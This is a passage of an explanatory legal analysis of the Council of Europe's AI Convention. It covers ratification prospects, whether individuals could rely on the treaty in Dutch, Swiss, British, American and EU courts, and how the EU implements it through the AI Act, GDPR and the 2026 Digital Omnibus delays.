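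A president can sometimes avoid that vote. Congress can approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, or the president can join on his own authority if existing law already lets the government carry out the agreement, as happened when the United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013. Biden's executive order on AI already set rules for federal agencies, so his officials could have argued similarly that the government was able to carry out the AI Convention. That argument would have been open to challenge, because the Convention also requires parties to address risks from private companies.

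President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. His administration's replacement rules still require agencies to test and assess "high-impact" AI before using it, so the main obstacle is policy rather than a lack of domestic rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The White House Accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary promises by American companies.

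The administration has not withdrawn the US signature, as far as the treaty register shows, so a later president could send the treaty to the Senate without signing it again. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention is a modest precedent. The United States signed it in 2001 and ratified it in 2006, after the Senate consented.

### Canada, Japan, Norway and Ukraine

Canada signed the convention on 11 February 2025, five weeks after its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. The cabinet can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote, but its policy before ratifying is to put the text before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days and to have any necessary legislation in place. Under a 1937 ruling by the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, the federal parliament cannot legislate on provincial matters, which include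 most employment law, to implement a treaty. Canada did not use the convention's reservation for federal states when it signed, but it still can when it ratifies. Missing legislation is a plausible cause of the delay, although Canada, like Britain, could rely on existing law.

Japan signed on the same day as Canada. Its constitution requires the Diet, the national parliament, to approve treaties. In May 2025 the Diet passed an AI law that promotes the technology and asks companies to cooperate with government policy, but sets no penalties for those that do not. Such a law would fit the treaty's option of applying "other appropriate measures" to companies. Japan would still need to show that it has adequate remedies and independent oversight for AI in the public sector. It is unclear whether officials are still working on those points or have given the treaty little priority.

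Norway's delay in ratifying is probably due to legislation. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of the EU's market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In June 2025, Norway's government published a draft law to bring the EU's AI Act into Norwegian law. The AI Act's rules would make it much easier for Norway to keep its promise to apply the treaty's main duties to companies. Iceland and Liechtenstein have also signed the AI Convention and face much the same task.

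Ukraine, by contrast, does not need a general AI law before it ratifies, because it has chosen "other appropriate measures" for companies. Its government has in any case planned to start with voluntary tools and legislate later. But parliament has to approve the treaty while the country is at war, and is unlikely to put it near the top of the agenda. Ukraine has also declared that the Convention will not apply in territory under Russian occupation until it regains control there.

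### Which states could bring it into force?

The treaty can take effect without the United Kingdom or the United States. Under Article 30, ratification by San Marino, with about 34,000 people, counts as much as ratification by the United Kingdom. The three EEA countries alone could meet the member-state condition, and one more signatory of any kind would then complete the five.

Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine are candidates for EU membership. They must align their laws with the EU's, including the AI Act, before they can join, so ratifying the AI Convention would require little extra work. Albania was also the first state to ratify the cybercrime convention. But four of the seven signed the AI Convention only in 2025 or 2026, and small administrations may prefer to wait until they have adapted their laws to the AI Act.

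### Why China would remain outside

A full set of 21 ratifications would not include China, because only the Council of Europe's member states, the EU and the non-member states that helped to draft the treaty can sign it. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* lists eleven such non-members. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, and the other six (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru) still can. Neither China nor India is on the list.

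Article 31 gives other states a narrower route, which opens only after the treaty enters into force. The Committee of Ministers can then invite a state to join if every Party agrees, so a single Party could keep China out. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to states that "share the same values" and opposes the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and censorship. China seems unlikely to apply on those terms, and the Parties seem unlikely to agree unanimously if it did. In July 2025 China proposed its own world organisation for AI cooperation.

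The United States could easily join as a legal matter, but this is politically unlikely. China would need both an invitation and a change of policy. If neither joins, the treaty will not bind the two countries that host most of the leading AI developers, but it would still apply to how Parties use those developers' products. For example, Norway's obligations would cover a Norwegian welfare office that used an American or Chinese model to assess claims.

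## Can a person rely on an AI treaty in a national court?

In most countries, a person probably could not win a case on the AI Convention alone. Its duties fall on governments, which may choose how to perform many of them, so a judge would usually need a domestic law to apply. The treaty could still help a claimant, because many courts try to read domestic law consistently with the state's international obligations. No court has interpreted the Convention yet, so predictions must rely on how judges have treated other treaties.

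Suppose the woman in the earlier example, whose benefit claim a welfare office scores for fraud with an AI system, is now a new applicant, and an official refuses her claim because of a high score. The refusal letter mentions the score but does not explain it. Suppose also that the treaty is in force and binds the country where she lives. She can use it in court only if it is part of that country's law and a judge can apply the article she cites without further legislation. If a statute conflicts with the article, she also needs the treaty to prevail.

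### How does a treaty enter domestic law?

Lawyers call a legal system monist if a ratified treaty immediately becomes part of domestic law, and dualist if the legislature has to enact it first. Even in a monist country, a person can't always rely on a treaty in court, because a judge can decline to apply a provision that is too vague.

The Netherlands is strongly monist. Under Article 93 of its constitution, treaty provisions that can bind everyone "by virtue of their contents" become binding once the government has published them. Article 94 forbids courts to apply a Dutch statute if doing so would conflict with such a provision. This gives treaties unusual weight, since Article 120 bars Dutch courts from reviewing acts of parliament against the constitution itself.

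A Dutch case about smoking in cafés shows that a court can apply a treaty directly even if it lets states decide how to comply. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires each party to adopt effective measures against smoke in indoor public places. In 2011 the Dutch government exempted small cafés without staff from its smoking ban, and a non-smokers' association sued. The government argued that the treaty left the choice of measures to each state. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the treaty still applied directly, because the required result was unconditional and precise enough for a judge to apply. The exemption was therefore invalid. Like the AI Convention, the tobacco treaty is a framework convention, and its wording resembles the AI Convention's "adopt or maintain measures".

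That judgment would help a Dutch claimant if the Netherlands were itself a Party to the AI Convention. But only the European Union is joining, so the treaty would apply in Dutch courts as part of EU law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision on whether the claimant could rely on it.

Switzerland is monist too, and Article 190 of its constitution requires courts to apply international law. A Swiss judge will apply a treaty provision directly if it is definite enough to decide a particular case, concerns the rights or duties of individuals, and is addressed to courts and officials rather than to the legislature. In 1994, in a case about university fees, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court refused to apply a treaty clause on gradually making higher education free, which it read as an instruction to lawmakers. In 1997 it accepted that a child could rely on the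 right to be heard in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A treaty normally prevails over a Swiss statute, but under a line of cases that began in 1973, courts may follow a later federal statute if parliament knowingly departed from the treaty, unless basic human rights are at stake.

The United Kingdom is dualist. The government makes treaties, but only Parliament can change the law, so a treaty gives nobody rights in court without an Act of Parliament. The House of Lords, then the highest court, applied this rule in 1989 after the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organisation, collapsed with huge debts. It held that creditors could not use the treaty that had created the Council to recover money from its member states. Lord Oliver said that a treaty is "not part of English law unless and until it has been incorporated" by legislation. The government lays treaties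 before Parliament for 21 sitting days, but this does not incorporate them, because Parliament passes no legislation in the process.

### Foster and Medellín in the United States

Although the US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", as a monist system would, American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing. Chief Justice John Marshall drew this distinction in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a dispute over land that Spain had granted before it ceded the territory. In an 1819 treaty, the United States had agreed that Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Marshall read this as a promise that Congress would confirm them, so courts could not apply the provision until Congress acted. Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the Supreme Court considered the Spanish text, which said that the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed",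 and Marshall held that the same article took effect by itself.

The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for his part in the murder of two teenage girls. A treaty on consular relations required the police to tell him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, but they never did. Mexico sued the United States before the International Court of Justice, which held in 2004 that American courts had to review the convictions of Medellín and about fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then instructed state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused because Medellín had raised the treaty violation too late under state rules.

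The US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. The judges accepted that the International Court of Justice's ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that the ruling was not domestic law that a Texas court had to apply. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with such rulings. Chief Justice John Roberts read these words as a commitment that the political branches would act in future, and noted that the article does not say "shall" or "must". The Supreme Court also held that the president could not on his own turn a treaty that was not self-executing into binding domestic law. Congress could have passed a law to carry out the ruling but did not, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

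Roberts added that courts generally presume even a self-executing treaty gives individuals no right to sue. An American claimant therefore has to show both that the treaty is law in the courts and that it gives her a right she can enforce. The Senate often removes any doubt by declaring that a treaty is not self-executing. It did this for the substantive articles of the main UN treaty on civil and political rights when it consented to it in 1992, and it would probably do the same with the AI Convention. The Convention allows no reservations except the one for federal states, but the Senate could argue that such a declaration concerns only American law and leaves the country's duties to other Parties unchanged.

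### The usual test for a self-executing provision

Courts word the test differently, but they usually ask whether a provision is clear, unconditional, meant for individuals, and complete without further legislation. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights passes easily because it begins with "everyone" and says that a person whose rights have been violated "shall have an effective remedy before a national authority". The AI Convention's article on remedies begins with "Each Party", so it addresses states rather than individuals.

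That difference would matter more in some countries than in others. The tobacco treaty also addresses "each party", but the Dutch judges applied it anyway because they could tell what result it required. American judges put more weight on whether the states that made the treaty, and the Senate that approved it, meant courts to apply it. The same provision could therefore be self-executing in the Netherlands but not in the United States.

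### When does an EU treaty have direct effect?

EU law calls this quality direct effect, and the EU's test for it applies to most of the people in Europe whom the AI Convention would cover. A treaty that the EU concludes binds its institutions and member states. It ranks below the EU's founding treaties but above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. However, a claimant normally cannot use the treaty to have a conflicting law set aside unless the provision she cites has direct effect.

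The Court of Justice decides case by case whether a person can rely on a treaty in a national court (direct effect). Gallo and Labus reviewed about 100 cases in *The direct effect (or lack thereof) of international law in the EU* (Yearbook of European Law, 2025) and traced the test to *Kupferberg* (1982), which concerned a German tax and a trade agreement with Portugal. If the treaty does not settle the question, the Court asks whether its nature and purpose allow direct effect. It then asks whether the particular provision is clear, precise and unconditional. The judges sometimes reverse this order, and sometimes also require that the provision give rights to individuals.

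The results depend heavily on the kind of treaty. The Court has found direct effect in many agreements between the EU and a single partner country, but seldom in treaties among many states. The Montreal Convention on air travel is one of the exceptions. Four judgments bear most closely on the AI Convention:

- In *Simutenkov* (2005), a Russian footballer in Spain challenged a limit on the number of foreign players. An agreement with Russia required member states to ensure that Russian workers faced no discrimination in their working conditions. The Court held that he could rely on it, even though the clause left some room for national rules.
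- In *Brown Bear* (2011), a Slovak environmental group wanted to take part in proceedings on exceptions to the protection of bears. It cited the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental justice. The Court found no direct effect because the clause applied only to people who met any criteria "laid down by national law".
- In *Air Transport Association of America* (2011), the Court refused to test an EU law against the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, partly because its parties could decide how, and how quickly, to meet their obligations.
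- In *SCF* (2012), an Italian royalties society wanted payment for music played in a dentist's surgery. A copyright treaty told states to adopt the necessary measures "in accordance with their legal systems". The Court held that such a provision needed further measures and gave individuals no rights to rely on in court.

Gallo and Labus criticize this record, arguing that the refusals often have more to do with politics than with law. With the World Trade Organization agreements, for instance, the Court wanted to leave EU negotiators as much room for manoeuvre as their American and Japanese counterparts have. That reason doesn't fit the AI Convention well, because states do not trade concessions in a human rights treaty. But as Gallo and Labus point out, states didn't trade concessions in the Aarhus Convention either, and the Court still refused to give several of its provisions direct effect.

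The EU increasingly excludes direct effect in the treaty itself, as it did in its trade agreements with Canada and the United Kingdom. Neither the AI Convention nor the Council of the European Union's decision approving it contains such a clause, but the decision says that the Union will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The Commission could cite this word as evidence that the Convention was not meant to have direct effect. Gallo and Labus doubt that a Council decision can legally take the question of direct effect away from the Court, but they think the judges would be unlikely to defy a decision that openly excluded it. The word "exclusively" is weaker evidence because it describes only how the Convention will be implemented, and the Court could reasonably give it little weight.

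### Would Articles 14 and 15 pass the test?

The woman would rely on Article 14(1) on remedies, Article 14(2)(c) on complaints and Article 15(1) on procedural safeguards. The table applies the four questions to the wording the Council of Europe adopted. No court has ruled on these questions, so the answers are analysis.

| | Article 14(1) | Article 14(2)(c) | Article 15(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it clear? | Fairly: "accessible and effective remedies" is a familiar standard | Yes: "an effective possibility" to "lodge a complaint" | Partly: "effective" safeguards, but only if AI "significantly impacts" rights |
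| Is it unconditional? | No: "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" | Mostly, though its stated aim is to support Article 14(1) | Doubtful: "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law" |
| Is it meant for individuals? | Only by implication | Yes: "persons concerned" | Yes: "persons affected thereby" |
| Is it complete without legislation? | No: "adopt or maintain measures" | Only where a competent authority already exists | Perhaps: "shall ensure" |
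| Likely result | Not self-executing | Probably not self-executing | Arguable, but more likely to fail than succeed |

Article 14(1) requires remedies only so far as other treaties already do, and only in a way "consistent with its domestic legal system". Almost the same phrase defeated the claim in *SCF*. A claimant's best reply is that "effective remedies" has a settled meaning. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the drafters deliberately took the term from older human rights treaties, and a remedy must be capable of directly putting the situation right. But a clear standard does not help her if the duty to meet it comes from another treaty, so she would do better to plead that treaty.

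The complaints provision in Article 14(2)(c) is more precise, because a judge can tell whether someone had a real chance to complain. If no authority accepted complaints about AI, however, a court could hardly create one, set its powers and fund it. Most welfare systems also let applicants appeal against a refusal, and a government would argue that the article requires nothing more. The provision would matter more to someone with no established route of appeal, such as a person whom police software has put on a watch list without her knowledge.

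Article 15(1) gives her the best argument. Its wording, "shall ensure", requires a result, as did the clause in *Simutenkov*, and it protects the people the AI system affects. A court could apply the article without creating a new institution. It could cancel the refusal because the welfare office had provided no effective safeguard, such as review by a person with authority to overrule the score, and send the case back for a new decision. Under the reasoning in the tobacco case, the state's freedom to choose among safeguards would not excuse providing none.

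The government would have two answers. First, according to the Explanatory Report, Article 15(1) obliges Parties to keep existing safeguards "available and effective" when AI is involved, which suggests that a court has to find the safeguard in some other law first. This is by far the stronger answer, and the main reason to expect the argument to fail in most courts. Second, the report leaves each Party to examine whether a system's impact is significant. That answer is weak in her case, because a refusal of income that someone needs to live on is surely significant.

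In an EU country, a claimant would also have to show that the Convention as a whole allows direct effect. The Convention is meant to protect people, unlike the law of the sea treaty, which the Court refused to apply in *Intertanko* (2008) because it gave rights to ships and not to their owners. But the Convention also lets Parties grade their measures by risk, choose how to deal with companies and settle disagreements among themselves, and in the Kyoto case the Court treated similar flexibility as a reason to refuse direct effect. The Court is more willing to find direct effect against a national measure than against EU legislation, which helps someone challenging a decision by a Dutch or French welfare office. Her chances would be much worse if she were complaining that the AI Act itself protects her too little.

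### Consistent interpretation

A treaty provision that a court can't apply directly may still affect how the court interprets domestic law. In *Brown Bear*, the Court of Justice held that the provision the environmental group relied on had no direct effect. But it also told the Slovak court to interpret its procedural rules, as far as possible, so that the group could bring its challenge, which gave the group much of what it wanted.

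This method would suit the welfare case. Suppose a statute requires the office to give "adequate reasons" for a refusal but does not specify whether it must explain an AI score. The woman could point out that Article 14 of the AI Convention requires enough information for her to contest a decision that the system "substantially informed". A court could then hold that reasons are adequate only if they tell her which facts raised the score. But if the statute says that the office need not disclose how it scores claims, a court cannot use the treaty to interpret it otherwise, because judges may choose only among the statute's possible meanings.

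English courts use the technique more cautiously. They presume that Parliament did not intend to break a treaty, but they apply this presumption mainly when a statute is ambiguous. In *Brind* (1991), journalists challenged a ban on broadcasting the voices of people who spoke for certain Northern Irish organisations. They argued that the minister had to use his broad statutory power in line with the European Convention on Human Rights, which Britain had ratified but not enacted. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that a broad power is not ambiguous merely because a minister can use it in ways that a treaty forbids.

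The American rule dates from *Murray v. The Charming Betsy* (1804), in which the Supreme Court said judges should not read an act of Congress as violating international law if another reading is possible. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule applies with full force to treaties that are not self-executing. The rule also concerns acts of Congress, while state law governs much of American welfare administration.

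### Judicial review and the right to sue

A claimant can also challenge the official decision itself. Courts in all these countries can overturn a decision that is irrational, unfair or badly reasoned, under rules that do not depend on a treaty. In 2017 the Netherlands' highest administrative court considered permits that relied on AERIUS, a program that calculates nitrogen pollution. The judges were concerned that people affected by a partly automated decision could not see how the program had reached its result. They held that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the result without waiting to be asked. The same reasoning would require a Dutch welfare office to explain the basis for a risk score.

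A treaty may add a little to such a case. In *Teoh* (1995), the High Court of Australia held that a father facing deportation could expect officials to treat his children's interests as a primary consideration, because Australia had ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Officials who meant to do otherwise had to give him a hearing first. Several judges of the same court doubted this idea in 2003, and English courts have never fully adopted it. The woman could cite *Teoh* in a British court, but she would be unwise to base her case on it.

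The surest way to let people rely on a treaty in a national court is to pass implementing legislation, as Britain did for the European Convention on Human Rights. The journalists in *Brind* could not rely on the Convention directly. Parliament later passed the Human Rights Act 1998, which makes it unlawful for a public authority to violate most Convention rights, lets victims sue, and requires courts to read statutes compatibly with those rights "so far as it is possible". British claimants have routinely relied on these rights in court since the Act took full effect in October 2000, although the Act did not change the state's duty under the Convention.

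What a statute says matters as much as whether the legislature passes it. A statute could carry out the AI Convention by letting a regulator inspect the welfare office and fine it. The woman could report the office to the regulator, but she could not sue under the statute unless it gave her that right. Switzerland is preparing a bill and will have to decide whether to include such a right.

### What could the woman plead in each country?

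| Country | Under the treaty itself | Under domestic law |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Article 15(1) as part of EU law, with a request that the judge refer the question to the Court of Justice | An objection and then an appeal, arguing that the office did not explain the score; remedies under the AI Act |
| Switzerland | Article 15(1), against a federal or cantonal office | The constitutional right to be heard, which includes a right to reasons; any new AI statute |
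| United Kingdom | Nothing | An appeal to an independent tribunal; the Human Rights Act; data protection and equality law |
| United States | Almost certainly nothing | A hearing under the rules of the benefit programme; the constitutional right to due process |

The British claimant has no treaty argument, but she may still be in one of the better positions. For most social security benefits, she can ask the department to reconsider its decision and then appeal to a tribunal, which can replace the decision with its own. If she can show that she meets the conditions for the benefit, she does not have to prove that the AI system was faulty.

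In the United States, the right to a hearing depends largely on the programme. Federal law guarantees one to people who are refused food assistance or Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The constitutional argument for a hearing is stronger for people who already receive a benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop welfare payments without first holding a hearing, but it has never squarely decided whether new applicants have the same protection.

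Even a complete win under the AI Convention would not give her the money. The treaty contains no right to a benefit, so the most a court could order under Articles 14 and 15 is a new decision, with an explanation and a proper review. The office could then refuse her again for reasons it can defend.

### Why can a declaration only inform interpretation?

None of the direct routes is available for a text like the Bletchley Declaration. Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution cover only treaties and the decisions of international institutions, not summit statements. The American rule on self-executing treaties also applies only to treaties. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the US Supreme Court rejected reliance on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a far weightier text, because it does not by itself impose obligations under international law. Courts usually interpret statutes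 consistently with international commitments to keep the state from breaching its obligations to other states, but this reason does not apply to a declaration that creates no obligations.

Judges may use a non-binding text as evidence of what a word means or what governments were trying to achieve. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a migrant worker in Belgium sought compensation for a hand disease that a European Commission recommendation had listed as occupational. The Court of Justice held that the recommendation gave him no rights, but that national judges had to take it into account when it helped them interpret national or EU law. That duty applies to recommendations by EU institutions, not to summit declarations, which a court would be free to ignore.

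The woman's lawyer could still quote the Bletchley text, in which governments recognised that "appropriate human oversight" and "bias mitigation" need to be addressed. If a statute required a "fair" procedure, a judge might cite those words to support a reading she had already reached on other grounds. But the declaration sets no standard for how much oversight is appropriate when an official relies on a fraud score.

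## How does the European Union give the AI Convention effect?

The European Union ratified the AI Convention without passing a new law to implement it. It relies on the AI Act and on older laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which together cover most of what the treaty requires. But much of the AI Act does not apply yet. Ten weeks after ratifying the treaty, the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which matter most for carrying out the treaty, until December 2027 at the earliest.

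### From signature to ratification

The Council of the European Union authorised signature of the AI Convention on 28 August 2024, and the EU signed it in Vilnius on 5 September. On 3 June 2025, in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), COM(2025) 265, the European Commission asked the Council to "conclude" the treaty, which in EU usage means agreeing to be bound by it.

The Council needed the European Parliament's consent because the two normally legislate together in this field. Parliament could accept or reject the treaty but not amend it. It consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council adopted its final decision on 21 April. It could act by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, and no national parliament had to vote. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May, twenty months after signing it.

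The legal basis for the decision is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise rules for its single market. This is an unusual basis for a human rights treaty, but the EU has no general power to legislate on human rights, and the AI Act rests mainly on the same article. The Commission argued that the treaty and the Act overlap enough to share a basis. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)264* (2024), it had written that the treaty's obligations "coincide" with those in the AI Act and other EU law. By 2025 it claimed only that the AI Act covers them "to a large extent", which is more accurate.

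### What does "exclusively" mean?

Under Article 3 of the decision by the Council of the European Union, the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and "other relevant Union acquis, where applicable". The *acquis* is the existing body of EU law. The Council lists the GDPR, two directives on discrimination, the Digital Services Act on online platforms, the rules on political advertising, and the laws on product safety and liability.

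The clause mainly limits the member states. The AI Act largely replaces national rules on selling and using AI systems, so a member state usually can't add its own restrictions unless the Act allows them, as it does for rules that protect workers. If France passed an AI Convention act that required impact assessments for systems the AI Act leaves unregulated, a company could argue in court that the French law conflicts with EU law. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, can include whatever its parliament will accept in its bill.

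In its declaration on companies, the EU promised to apply the treaty's main duties, in Chapters II to VI, to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. This is the stricter of the two options in Article 3 of the Convention. But the EU will also apply these duties "through the implementation of" the AI Act, so in practice companies must do what the Act and other EU laws require.

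### Which EU rules carry out which duties?

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The others are listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, policing, migration and access to public benefits. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

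| Duty in the AI Convention | Main EU rules | Do they apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks to human rights (Article 16) | AI Act, Articles 9 and 27; data protection impact assessments under the GDPR | Only the GDPR assessments |
| Consider bans (Article 16(4)) | AI Act, Article 5 | Yes |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 15(2)) | AI Act, Article 50 | Yes |
| Give people enough information to contest a decision (Article 14) | AI Act, Article 86; GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The GDPR rules do; Article 86 has little or no effect yet |
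| Let people complain (Article 14) | AI Act, Article 85; GDPR, Article 77 | Yes |
| Protect privacy (Article 11) | GDPR; a separate directive for the police | Yes |
| Independent oversight (Article 26) | National regulators; the Commission's AI Office; rights bodies under Article 77 of the AI Act | Yes, though some national authorities are late |

Suppose the woman whose benefit claim a welfare office refused because of a high fraud score lives in an EU country. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Once the high-risk rules apply to her case, the provider will have to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, covering risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

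The welfare office will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before it first uses the system. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what the office will do if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator for AI products. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary company that sorts job applications with AI doesn't have to do this assessment, although its system is also high-risk.

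Article 86 will give the woman a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, even though an official made the final decision. The article corresponds closely to Article 14 of the Convention.

Article 85 of the AI Act already lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but this right is weaker than its GDPR counterpart. A data protection authority has to handle a complaint and report the outcome, and the complainant can go to court if she hears nothing for three months. The market surveillance authority only has to take a complaint into account in its work. The rules that a welfare office might break also do not apply yet, so a person affected by its use of AI has no breach to complain about.

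Under Article 77, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities, can obtain the records that companies and public bodies keep under the AI Act. An equality body investigating the fraud scores could use these records to check whether the system flags immigrants more often. Since a July 2026 amendment, it has to request them through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. The equality body can still ask the welfare office directly if another law gives it that power.

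Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. The Commission must review the list regularly, so the EU can easily show that it meets the Convention's requirement to assess whether bans are needed.

Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking a ban, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. They may have less power over the welfare office, because each member state decides how far its regulator can fine public bodies. The Act's list of duties that carry the 3% fine also omits Articles 27 and 86, so the consequences for a deployer that skips its impact assessment or refuses to explain a decision depend largely on national law.

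### What can she use today?

Her best rights at present come from data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that supplying a complex formula would not be enough.

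These judgments would help her if the official refused her claim largely because of the score, but much less if he could show that he weighed the score against other evidence. The Convention's duty covers both situations because it applies when a system "substantially informed" a decision.

### What does EU law leave out?

The Convention covers any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, whereas most of the AI Act's duties apply only to the uses it lists. For example, Annex III of the Act includes police software that assesses whether a person is likely to offend, but generally not software that predicts which streets will have more crime, even though such predictions can lead police to send more patrols to a minority neighbourhood. The Act leaves another gap by exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk, though this exemption does not cover systems that profile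 individuals, such as those that score people for fraud risk.

EU discrimination law is also uneven. Its directive on race covers social security, education and housing, but the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work. Anyone challenging a welfare system that treated disabled applicants worse would have to rely on other rules, such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights or national law.

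Compensation is another weak point, because the AI Act gives people harmed by AI no right to it. The GDPR gives them that right if the harm was caused by unlawful use of personal data. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, expressly cover software. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination.

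Security is the largest exclusion. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council's decision describes national security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention" but omits the treaty's condition that such activities respect human rights law. It also instructs the Commission, which represents the EU at the Conference of the Parties, not to discuss or take a position on these activities there, even if another government asks about them.

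### How far does the AI Act apply in December 2026?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act, most of which had not yet taken effect. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, eight days before the EU ratified the Convention. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to start.

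| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans in Article 5 | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and the right to complain | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
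| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Same |

The lawmakers explained the delay by saying that the technical standards on how companies should comply were late, and so were the national authorities. Both problems were real, but the EU and its member states had largely caused them.

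The woman's case depends on the last row of the table. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the rules start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the welfare office bought its scoring system in 2026, it might not owe her an explanation under the AI Act until then. The delay leaves the 2030 deadline unchanged but gives providers sixteen more months to put systems on the market under the old terms. A private company can keep using such a system indefinitely if the design stays the same. The provider can also keep selling copies of it under those terms, because the date of the first copy determines whether the rules apply.

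Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 itself, which is in a different chapter from the high-risk rules, so a claimant whose case involves a newer system might argue that her right to an explanation began in August 2026. That argument would probably fail, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

The Omnibus also changed the substance of several rules:

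- Companies and public bodies no longer have to "ensure" that their staff know enough about AI. They have to take measures to support that knowledge.
- A provider that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk must still register it in a public database, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. The Commission had wanted to abolish this registration altogether.
- Machinery will follow its own safety law instead of most of the AI Act. The Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.
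- Organisations may use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to look for bias in any AI system where this is strictly necessary. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could rely on this rule.

The last change could help uncover discrimination. But in *The AI Omnibus*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch fears that this change and a separate data protection proposal will together make the use of sensitive data routine. The group also points out that the new bans do not cover emotion recognition used on migrants.

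Lawmakers strengthened enforcement in one area by making the AI Office the only regulator for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect company premises, impose daily penalties and fine companies for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the Office can make them binding and punish the company for breaking them, which nobody could do with the Seoul promises. The welfare office itself would remain under its national regulator.

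In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council wrote that the changes would not reduce the level of protection. That is hard to accept for the period of the delay, when people lack rights they would otherwise have had. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected in *AI Omnibus deal* that the EU was weakening the Act "before key safeguards have even started to apply". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) made a similar criticism in *AI Omnibus* (2026), but acknowledged that negotiators had rejected some of the most dangerous proposals. On the text alone, the delay seems a bigger loss than any of the permanent cuts.

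### Does the treaty stop the EU from weakening the AI Act?

Article 216(2) TFEU makes treaties the EU concludes binding on its institutions. This supports the argument that Parliament and the Council could not lawfully weaken the AI Act below what the Convention requires.

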